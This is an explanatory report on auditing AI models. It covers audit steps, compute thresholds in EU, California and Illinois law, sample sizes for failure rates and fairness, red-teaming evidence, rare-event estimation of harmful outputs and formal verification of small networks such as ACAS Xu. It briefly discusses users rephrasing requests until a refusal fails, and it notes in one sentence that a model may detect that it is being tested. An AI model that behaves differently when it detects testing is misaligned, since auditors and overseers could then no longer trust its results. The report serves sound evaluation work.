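# Technical auditing of frontier-scale and narrow AI models

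## Technical audits, frontier-scale models and narrow models

In a technical audit, someone other than an AI model's builders uses tests or inspection to check a claim about the model or its compliance with a rule. For example, a bank may claim that its loan-scoring model treats men and women alike, or a chatbot developer may claim that its newest model refuses to help with weapons. Customers and regulators mostly can't check such claims, because the model and the evidence about it are on the company's computers. The company can check them, but it has a commercial interest in the result. Outside auditors are meant to provide an independent check, much as accountants do for company finances.

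An auditor can analyze some small, single-purpose models almost completely. Nearly every step of the same procedure is hard to carry out on the largest general-purpose models, which the newest audit laws address.

The terms "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" are used loosely, as if they meant the same thing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, distinguishes them. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of a model, a system or the organization running it. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing it used in training. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified outsider examines evidence in order to vouch for a claim or for compliance with a standard. The audit it proposes covers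 a whole company, including its records and staff. A technical audit is the part of that work that examines the model.

An evaluation is one part of an audit. If a model answers 80% of a set of medical questions correctly, that is an evaluation result, and the developer may well have produced it. It becomes audit evidence when an outsider compares it with a claim, asks whether those questions were the right ones, and signs the conclusion. Judging whether the questions were the right ones is hard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure.

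In a paperwork check, unlike a technical audit, the reviewer reads the company's risk policy, confirms that a manager signed it and checks that the test reports are on file. This can catch a company that never ran its tests, but not one with complete paperwork and a model that misbehaves, because the reviewer doesn't examine the model.

### One audit in five steps

For example, a bank that scores loan applications with a small model might hire an auditor to check the model for sex discrimination.

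The audit starts from a claim, which has to be precise enough that evidence could show it to be false. "Our model is fair" is too vague. A testable version would be "Among applicants with a clean repayment record, the model approves men and women at rates no more than five percentage points apart", which specifies the group, the quantity and the limit.

Next the auditor needs *access*, meaning a way to run the model and realistic applications to run through it. Suppose the bank hands over a working copy, and the auditor randomly draws 10,000 past applications from the bank's records, half from men and half from women, all with clean repayment histories. The auditor draws the sample because the bank could leave out applications that would make the model look bad.

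The tests here are fairly routine. The auditor feeds the applications into the model and records its decisions. A second run with only each applicant's sex switched would show whether the model reacts to that entry directly.

The next step is *analysis*. Suppose the model approves 62% of the men and 58% of the women. The four-point gap is within the limit. But the 10,000 applications are only a sample, and the usual 95% margin of error on this gap is about two points either way, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from two to six points.

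The *finding* therefore has to be that the observed gap meets the limit, but the sample doesn't rule out a breach, and a bigger sample would probably settle the matter. A careful auditor also records which version of the model was tested and when. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

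Each of these steps is harder with a frontier model. The claim being audited might be that the model won't give expert-level help with a biological weapon, which is among the dangers listed in Illinois's new audit law. The auditor has no file of past applications to show what a malicious user might ask, so they have to invent the questions. The developer may limit what the auditor sees, and specialists may disagree about which answers amount to real help. If the auditor can't get the model to help, that result depends partly on how hard they tried.

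### Size and breadth

A narrow model does one defined task, such as scoring loan applications or reading scans. A frontier-scale model is a general-purpose model trained with about as much computing as the most capable models of its time. The two terms mix two separate properties, size and breadth. Size is how much computing went into training the model and how many adjustable internal numbers (parameters) it has. Breadth is the range of tasks it can do. Four examples show how size and breadth can vary separately.

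A loan-scoring model is typically small and narrow. It might combine a few dozen facts about an applicant using a few hundred parameters, which an auditor could print out and read in one sitting. It produces one number, and everybody agrees on what it is for.

A driverless-car system is large but narrow. Its single task is driving, and a crash is a clear failure. But the networks that turn camera and radar signals into steering can have many millions of parameters, and the system may have to drive on any street in any weather. An auditor knows exactly what the system is supposed to do but can't list every situation it will face.

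A small open-weight chatbot is one that runs on a laptop and whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. An auditor can inspect every parameter without asking permission. But people will use the chatbot for tax questions, computer code and marriage advice, so the auditor has no obvious list of things to test.

A frontier model is large and general, and usually its developer keeps the parameters secret as well.

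Larger models are generally harder to inspect internally or prove things about, while models with a wider range of uses make it harder to decide what to test. Auditing a driverless car mainly involves the first problem, and auditing a laptop chatbot mainly involves the second. Small models are therefore not always easy to audit, though those built for one job often are.

### The compute thresholds

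Legislators need a threshold that companies can check for themselves, and they have mostly based it on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Illinois also uses 10²⁶, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law's definitions and thresholds as closely tracking California's.

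A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A chatbot with 3 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³ operations, about 2% of the EU threshold. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 35 trillion tokens needs 1.05 × 10²⁶, which exceeds both the EU threshold and the 10²⁶ threshold.

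The statutes also test for breadth, because a compute threshold alone would measure only size. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (a text printed before final passage) covers only "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A driverless-car system therefore falls outside the law, however much compute it took. The Illinois compute total also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

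Legislators worry about harm, and they use compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, describes the tradeoff. More compute tends to mean a more capable model, and companies can measure compute objectively and estimate it before training begins, so they know early whether a law will cover them. But stacked proxies drift from their purpose. As training methods improve, developers can build highly capable models with less compute, and those models fall below a fixed threshold.

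The EU partly addresses this by letting its Commission also designate models below 10²⁵ operations based on their capabilities. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, took another approach. It set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for general models, but a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The drafters were more worried about the possible misuse of these much narrower models than about their size.

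Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best, regardless of the compute used to train it. This definition follows the danger more closely than a compute threshold does, and it adjusts as the field advances. But a developer can't be sure of a model's status until somebody has tested it, and the status can change when a competitor releases something better. I suspect most drafters of statutes will keep preferring a compute threshold.

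### What the auditor can see

Auditors classify their access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the auditor sees only outputs, such as "approved" after submitting an application. With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some intermediate values, such as the probability the model gave to each possible answer, which would show that one applicant passed easily and another narrowly. White-box access includes the model's internal values or its weights (the parameters that training adjusts), so the auditor can trace how an input became an output or alter the model and observe the effect. The laptop chatbot gives white-box access to anyone who downloads it, whereas a member of the public with a subscription to a frontier model has only black-box access. None of these levels includes other evidence about the model, such as training records and interviews with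 staff, which an auditor has to negotiate separately.

### Who has to be audited, as of December 2026

Under some laws, an "audit" covers the model or the system built on it, while under others it covers the company's conduct, meaning whether the company keeps its own safety promises and follows the law's procedures.

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, belongs to the first group. Employers there may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor examines the tool's results by comparing how often it selects or favorably scores people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

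The EU's AI Act covers narrow and general models under separate rules. Its "high-risk" category is a list of uses, and examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include credit scoring and CV-sorting software. Providers of high-risk systems must assess whether the system and their own quality management conform to the Act, and in some cases an outside body must take part. These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and hiring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

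The delay is partly because assessors had no standards to assess against. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026. By then the bodies had published one harmonised standard, on providers' quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The EU is further along with general-purpose models. Its rules for them have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. The rules cover evaluation of the model itself: developers must evaluate models that pose systemic risk, and the EU's AI Office can run its own evaluations. For AI systems under its direct supervision, the amended Act also lets the office order access, inspect premises and appoint independent auditors. These powers let the office investigate both the technology and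 the company, but they do not provide for an auditor to be appointed every year.

Illinois will require yearly audits under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. In the engrossed text, the requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act and its own published safety framework. The auditor can see any material reasonably necessary to do this, but the audit provision does not require anyone to test a model.

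California's SB 53 leaves companies to design and disclose their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The title of a Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), sums up this approach. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two other California measures from 2026 that deal with auditors. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for them, and AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars anyone outside it from selling AI audits. As the coalition describes them, neither measure directs auditors to a particular model or company.

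Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead a bill in Congress similar to Illinois's, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists it as introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and sent to committee. It too uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes an annual "independent compliance audit" of large developers, which again would examine company conduct. Press coverage tends not to distinguish this from testing models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supported the audit requirement, but its headline suggests that auditors would test the models.

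The nearest deadline comes from a voluntary pledge. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September 2026 and have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and it is unclear what they will examine. The White House's list of commitments assigns monitoring model safety to a new internal team at each company, and the entry for the auditor reads only "Hire an external auditor".

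## What a model is tested against, and how many tests are enough

Auditors of chatbots have no equivalent of the loan auditor's file of past applications. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue that this lack undermines audit rules first written for single-task systems. Tests of a single-task model can be *targeted*, because the model's purpose is known; *well scoped*, because evaluators can define the inputs it will receive; and *reproducible*, meaning that a second evaluator with the same inputs, outputs and metrics gets the same result. Wang and colleagues argue that tests of general-purpose models lose all three properties.

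For a narrow model, evaluators usually rely on a held-out test set, made up of past cases with known outcomes that the developer kept out of training. A lender with 50,000 old loans might train on 40,000 and use the other 10,000 to see how well the model predicts repayment by borrowers who weren't in the training data. The lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, but most of the outcomes it needs are known and not in dispute. An outsider can also hold the test set. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends that impartial third parties build the dataset, keep the test portion secret and score competing models on it. However, researchers in fields with this arrangement have tended to focus on the single accuracy figure and neglect everything else.

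Developers train chatbots to predict the next word, and they have no set of correct outcomes for requests like "help me write to my landlord". Evaluators instead use benchmarks, sets of specially written questions, often multiple choice, meant to measure a general ability such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that these questions often look little like the work people give the models. A model that picks the right answer on a law exam may still misquote a case in a brief. Customers also adapt the model with their own instructions and further training, which can change its behavior even on a seemingly identical task. A published benchmark may also have been in the training data, because developers train on so much public text.

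Test results are also less reproducible because chatbots choose their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight chatbot, with the majority verdict from 20 runs of the same prompt under different random settings. A single answer matched the majority 92.5% of the time, so an auditor who asked each question once would misjudge about one prompt in thirteen. Repeating each prompt reduces this problem, and three answers per prompt raised the agreement to 95%.

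The three properties depend on the task at least as much as on the model. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to guess people's occupations from short biographies. The task had known answers, a defined kind of input and a numerical score to check, so they could test this one use of a general model much as they would test a narrow model. The result gives very little evidence of how well GPT-4.1-mini would work as a tutor or a programmer.

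Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) go further in *Beyond Benchmarks*, arguing that no benchmark, however large, can show how a deep-learning model will behave in future. Regulators can crash-test a car at 50 km/h and infer that it is safe at 30 because physics connects the two cases, but no comparable theory connects one chatbot answer to the next. Their example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator writes six test requests, and every dangerous one happens to contain the word "help". A toy that refuses whenever it detects "help" gets a perfect score, but then explains bomb-making to a child who asks without using that word.

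This is a good argument against small, handwritten tests, but it doesn't hold for all tests. Pollsters can get a decent estimate of the vote from a random sample without a theory of how each voter decides. If the regulator drew several thousand requests at random from children's real conversations with the toy, the "help" shortcut would soon show up, because children ask for help with homework too. The failure rate in that sample would be a fair estimate of the rate in next week's conversations, as long as children kept asking for the same sorts of things.

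### From a clean result to a failure rate

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets, and an auditor runs *n* independent tests. The chance that the model passes every one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the failure rate that a clean result makes implausible, the auditor sets this chance to 5% and solves for *n*:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a model has zero failures in *n* tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the example of AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 prompts. A clean run on it rules out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above about 0.57%. The model could still fail on one request in 174, which isn't very reassuring for a product with millions of users.

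If the auditor sees a failure, more tests are needed to support the same claim. The table gives the number needed for each claim at 95% confidence.

| Claim: the model fails less often than | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

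These numbers make a bad model unlikely to pass, but they can also fail a good one. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 and the model's true rate is 1 in 2,000. The model will complete 3,000 tests without a failure only about 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems that work within defined conditions, therefore limits the chances of both passing a bad model and failing a good one. In this example, the auditor could run about 19,500 tests and allow up to 12 failures. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would then pass about 80% of the time, while a model at the limit would still pass no more than 5% of the time.

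These figures include only the failures that the grader detects. A person, or more often another model, has to judge every answer, and if that grader misses half of the harmful ones, the true upper bound on the failure rate is twice the calculated one.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should move an auditor who is undecided between some harm rate and half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts favors the lower one by about 14 to 1. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same run favors the lower one by only 1.3 to 1. Even 100,000 clean prompts can't shift the odds by a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are big enough for common kinds of harm but about a thousand times too small for rare ones. For rare catastrophic harms, an auditor would need another kind of evidence.

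Fairness claims need a different formula, because the auditor is comparing two rates. With *n* cases in each group and approval rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*). A margin of two percentage points takes about 4,800 cases per group, and halving the margin takes four times as many. The bank's auditor, who found a four-point gap against a five-point limit, would need about 18,400 applications from each sex to bring the margin down to one point. A big bank may well have them. But if only 300 past applicants belong to some minority, a comparison with an equally small sample has a margin of eight points. Even unlimited applications from everybody else would only bring it down to a little under six. (New York's hiring law uses a ratio of selection rates instead of a gap, and small groups cause trouble there too.)

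### Random users and determined ones

A model that takes 20 yes/no fields has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. If the model is small, an auditor can run it on all of them instead of sampling. A 100-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible forms. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test.

This difference has no effect on the formulas above. Three thousand random tests with no failures give the same bound for both models, provided the auditor draws each model's tests from the same mix of inputs it will receive after release. For loan applications, it is reasonable to assume that the tests match later use, at least until the economy or the bank's customers change.

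A failure rate measured on random phrasings doesn't apply to users who look for failures. Someone who wants weapon instructions will try one phrasing, see a refusal, change it and try again. Suppose one phrasing in a million works. A random test of 3,000 phrasings would almost certainly find no failures, and the auditor could correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for random phrasings. But once somebody finds a phrasing that works and posts it online, the failure rate among people who copy it may be close to 100%.

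Repeating a harmful request can eventually get a harmful answer, even without clever rewording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight chatbots 313 straightforward harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer 1.6% of the time when sampled once per request, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when each was sampled 10,000 times. The number of samples also affected how the models ranked. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B after a few samples, but to more of them after about 1,000. With enough ordinary users, some will run into such answers too. At a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day.

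The formulas also require independent tests, but developers often report results that don't meet this requirement. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero failure counts that AI developers have published. The OpenAI result it selected comes from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's comes from a set of challenge tasks with 30 attempts at each, and Google's Gemini report counts a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds. None of these totals can be used directly in a formula for independent trials. Suppose an auditor runs 100 tasks with 30 attempts each and sees no failures. Treating the attempts as 3,000 independent tests gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But if attempts at the same task nearly always turn out the same way, the results amount to only about 100 independent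 tests, and the bound is closer to 3%. An auditor can't calculate any bound from a reported "0%" without the number of tests.

An auditor can try to solve the problem by attacking the model, which AI companies call red-teaming. Kaur shows that a failed campaign can be strong evidence of safety if the method breaks unsafe models much more often than safe ones. Suppose it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. When testing for a harm rate near 1 in 1,000, a single failed campaign would then provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts. If the method breaks 90% of both kinds, a failed campaign provides no evidence. These percentages are only illustrative. In a real audit, somebody would have to measure them by trying the method on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and published attack success rates usually cover only one of the two groups. The evidence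 is weaker still if the model can detect that it is being tested.

### Narrow models that are hard to test

Even for driving, a single task with obvious failures, the amount of testing needed is daunting. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing that a driverless fleet is no worse takes about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

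That is the easiest case, since it assumes a perfect record. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so it would take fewer miles to compare injury rates: 3.9 million failure-free miles to show that the cars match human drivers, and 161 million to show a 20% improvement.

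Google's driverless fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had driven only about 1.3 million miles by 2015, too few to compare its injury or death rates with those of human drivers. Waymo has since driven much further and reports a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. Comparing death rates takes more miles because deaths are rarer. In 2013, there was about one death per 100 million miles of human driving, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have roughly a one-in-three chance of covering that distance without a death.

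Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't establish safety before release, and recommended simulations, pilot programs and rules that adapt as evidence comes in. The early miles in a long record may also be out of date, because they were driven with software that the company has since replaced.

Small models can be hard to test for a different reason. They may discriminate against a combination of attributes without discriminating on any one of them alone. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an imaginary classifier that approves every black man and every white woman, and nobody else. If the population splits evenly by race and sex, the classifier approves half of each race and half of each sex. An auditor who checks race and sex separately will miss that it rejects every black woman and every white man.

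The obvious remedy is to check the combinations, but they multiply quickly. With *d* yes/no attributes, Kearns and colleagues count 2ᵈ groups, so ten attributes give 1,024. Collecting enough data is manageable, they show, because the required sample grows only in proportion to *d*. (The auditor does need to correct for the number of comparisons. Separate tests at the 5% level would flag about 51 of the 1,024 groups even if the model were perfectly fair.)

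Finding the worst-treated group is the hard part. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to finding the simple rule that best fits noisy data, a learning-theory problem that no known method solves efficiently in the worst case, even for rules as plain as "has attributes A, C and F". But machine-learning programs routinely find good rules on real data, so an auditor can search for the group by training a simple model to predict, from protected attributes alone, whom the audited model will reject. Kearns and colleagues found this search practical on a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes.

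I would trust such a search more when it finds a badly treated group than when it finds none. The auditor can confirm a finding by counting, preferably on fresh data, but a program that finds nothing may have missed a group. Such groups turn up in practice. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up by Kearns and co-authors found that common methods for making models fair often satisfied the limits for each attribute separately but left substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

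### Getting more out of each test

An auditor who fixes the sample size in advance may not need most of it, because the first few hundred cases will reveal a blatantly unfair model. But checking the results every day and stopping at the first statistically significant gap makes it more likely that a fair model will be judged unfair, since each check is another chance for a false alarm. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2023) offers a method that lets the auditor check as often as they like without this problem.

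The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the model favors, say, men. Each round takes one man and one woman and multiplies the money by

1 + λ × (decision for the man − decision for the woman)

where an approval counts as 1, a rejection as 0, and λ is the stake. With a stake of 0.4, the money grows by 40% if the model approves only the man, shrinks by 40% if it approves only the woman, and otherwise stays put. If the model is fair, the bet has no edge, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 5%. So the auditor can stop and report unfairness the moment it reaches $20. If the model approves 70% of men and 50% of women, this takes roughly 70 pairs with the best stake. The auditor doesn't know the best stake in advance, so the method adjusts it after every round, and it can also switch to betting on women.

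For a claim with a tolerance, such as the bank's five points, the auditor subtracts the tolerance from each round's difference and runs two bets, one in each direction. The expected time to detect a violation depends on how far the true gap exceeds the tolerance. A gap one point over the tolerance takes roughly four times as long to detect as a gap two points over.

Chugg and colleagues tried the method on credit, census and insurance data. It usually caught unfair models sooner than conventional tests with the same rate of false alarms. When the researchers repeated conventional tests without correction, they got far too many false alarms. The method also worked when they swapped a fair model for an unfair one partway through, which makes it suitable for monitoring a model after release. But it cannot show that a model is fair. A fair model has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering the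 stopping rule, so its auditor usually runs out of money or patience first, and needs an ordinary margin of error to say how large a gap might remain.

Auditors can also use fewer tests by choosing them carefully. Hartmann and colleagues measure unfairness as the gap between two groups in how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. After each batch of queries, their method trains two small stand-in models to match every answer so far, within a tolerance, one with the largest possible gap and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two, and the method next queries the cases where the stand-ins disagree most.

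The researchers first audited a small hate-speech classifier in which they had planted a severe bias. Their method needed 144 queries on average to get within 0.02 of the true gap, while ordinary sampling balanced by group needed 5,956. With GPT-4.1-mini and the biographies, their method needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling needed 1,748. The advantage shrinks when the auditor can accept a rougher answer. Getting within 0.05 on the biographies took 148 queries with their method and 212 with ordinary sampling.

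To get these savings, the auditor needs a pool of cases with known answers and group labels, about 50,000 in each experiment, and has to retrain the stand-ins repeatedly, which uses a lot of computing. On GPT-4.1-mini, the method did worse than ordinary sampling for the first 100 or so queries. The interval between the stand-ins was also less reliable there, because a small stand-in imitates a large commercial model poorly. Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the interval as a working guide rather than a guarantee. An auditor who can make a few thousand queries may prefer plain random sampling, because its margin of error is easier to defend in a dispute.

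Neither method helps much with failures that never appear in the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of such failures by extrapolating from the riskiest requests in a test set. A request that the model refuses every time in testing still has some small probability of producing a harmful answer, and that probability varies a lot from request to request. The paper measures it for each test request and finds that the highest probability, *p*, grows in a regular way as the number of requests increases. In the paper's formula, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln(*p*) by the same factor.

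Suppose that among 1,000 test requests, the cutoff for the riskiest 1% is a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the cutoff for the riskiest 0.1% is one in 10,000. Between the two cutoffs, −ln(*p*) falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the chance is about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. The auditor therefore has reason to expect harmful answers after release, even though none appeared in testing.

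Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 requests to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, and 86% of these misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. These estimates are rough, but a clean test result would have given none. The forecasts depend on the ten riskiest requests in the test set, so an unrepresentative sample can make them inaccurate. The researchers did not check forecasts more than three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test set, and they assumed that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. An attacker who adapts to the model violates that assumption, which the rule of three also relies on.

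The forecast also requires each request's probability of harm, and measuring that directly means sending the same request thousands of times. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples. They alter the model's internal values so that it often gives harmful answers, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one. If the altered version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth of a failure. On small open-weight models, this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

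The shortcut requires white-box access, which outside auditors of frontier models seldom have. It can also fail badly, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original does produce. The auditor then either misses that kind of failure or sees it once and gives it a very large weight, and the estimate becomes useless. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered model by sampling from the original and repeatedly shifting computation toward partial answers that seem to be heading for the rare event. The method identifies these answers from the model's internal values, so it needs deep access too.

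Research on estimating the rarest events still uses toy models. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in language models of one to four layers. Some earlier methods often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest events, and another tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that the method that overestimates may be the better choice for audits of catastrophic risks, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed disaster.

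## Proving that a small network obeys a rule on every input

Random tests can't show that a model never fails. For some small networks, an auditor can do better with *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that the model meets a specification for every input in a stated range. A specification is a statement of what the model must or must not do, precise enough to test. Within the stated range, a proof leaves an attacker nothing to find. (Cryptographic proofs that a company ran a test honestly are a different thing.)

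The auditor needs the network's weights, a rule and a program called a verifier. Write *f* for the network, *X* for the set of inputs and *S* for the set of safe outputs. The verifier has to establish that

f(x) ∈ S for every x in X

or else find a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output falls outside *S*. Since *X* may contain infinitely many inputs, such as every distance between one and two kilometers, the verifier can't run the network on each of them. It works from the weights and calculates with whole ranges of inputs at once.

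### A proof by hand

Many networks consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Suppose a drone has two altitude sensors, each giving a reading between 0 and 1, and a tiny network measures how far apart the readings are:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The rule is that *y* must never exceed 1.5.

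The simplest method, interval propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. Both readings are between 0 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, and h₁ is between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so their sum, *y*, is between 0 and 2. This range is correct, but it doesn't prove the rule, because 2 is above the limit.

The bound is loose because the calculation allows h₁ and h₂ to both equal 1, which would require each reading to exceed the other. The verifier can tighten it by splitting the first unit into two cases:

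- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. So y ≤ 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is x₂ − x₁, which is again at most 1. So y ≤ 1.

Every pair of readings falls into one of these cases, so *y* never exceeds 1 and the rule holds.

Interval propagation is a form of abstract interpretation, which replaces the exact set of values a network can produce with a simpler shape that contains them all. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, if the shape satisfies the rule, the network must too. But a shape that breaks the rule, like the first interval above, doesn't prove that the network breaks it. More elaborate shapes give tighter bounds because they track how values depend on one another. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), abstract interpretation can make "stupid mistakes" when its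 bounds are too loose, but works well in practice.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Each ReLU unit has two cases, so verifying a network with *n* of them may require 2ⁿ splits, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Before 2017, specialized verifiers could handle only networks with 10 or 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that could avoid most of the splitting.

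They tried it on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers were exploring whether 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes could replace the table. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system advises the option with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even without a single failure, by the rule of three, those simulations would have ruled out only failure rates above 1 in 500,000.

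Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It combines the network's equations with the opposite of the rule, then looks for values that satisfy both. If none exist, the network can't break the rule. During the search, some ReLU units may have impossible values, such as an input of −1 and an output of 0.5. Reluplex repairs these one by one, and splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

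| Rule for the aircraft networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two rules) | Proved for all 42 networks tested on each | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
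| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on the one network tested | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample found in the one network tested | 11 hours |

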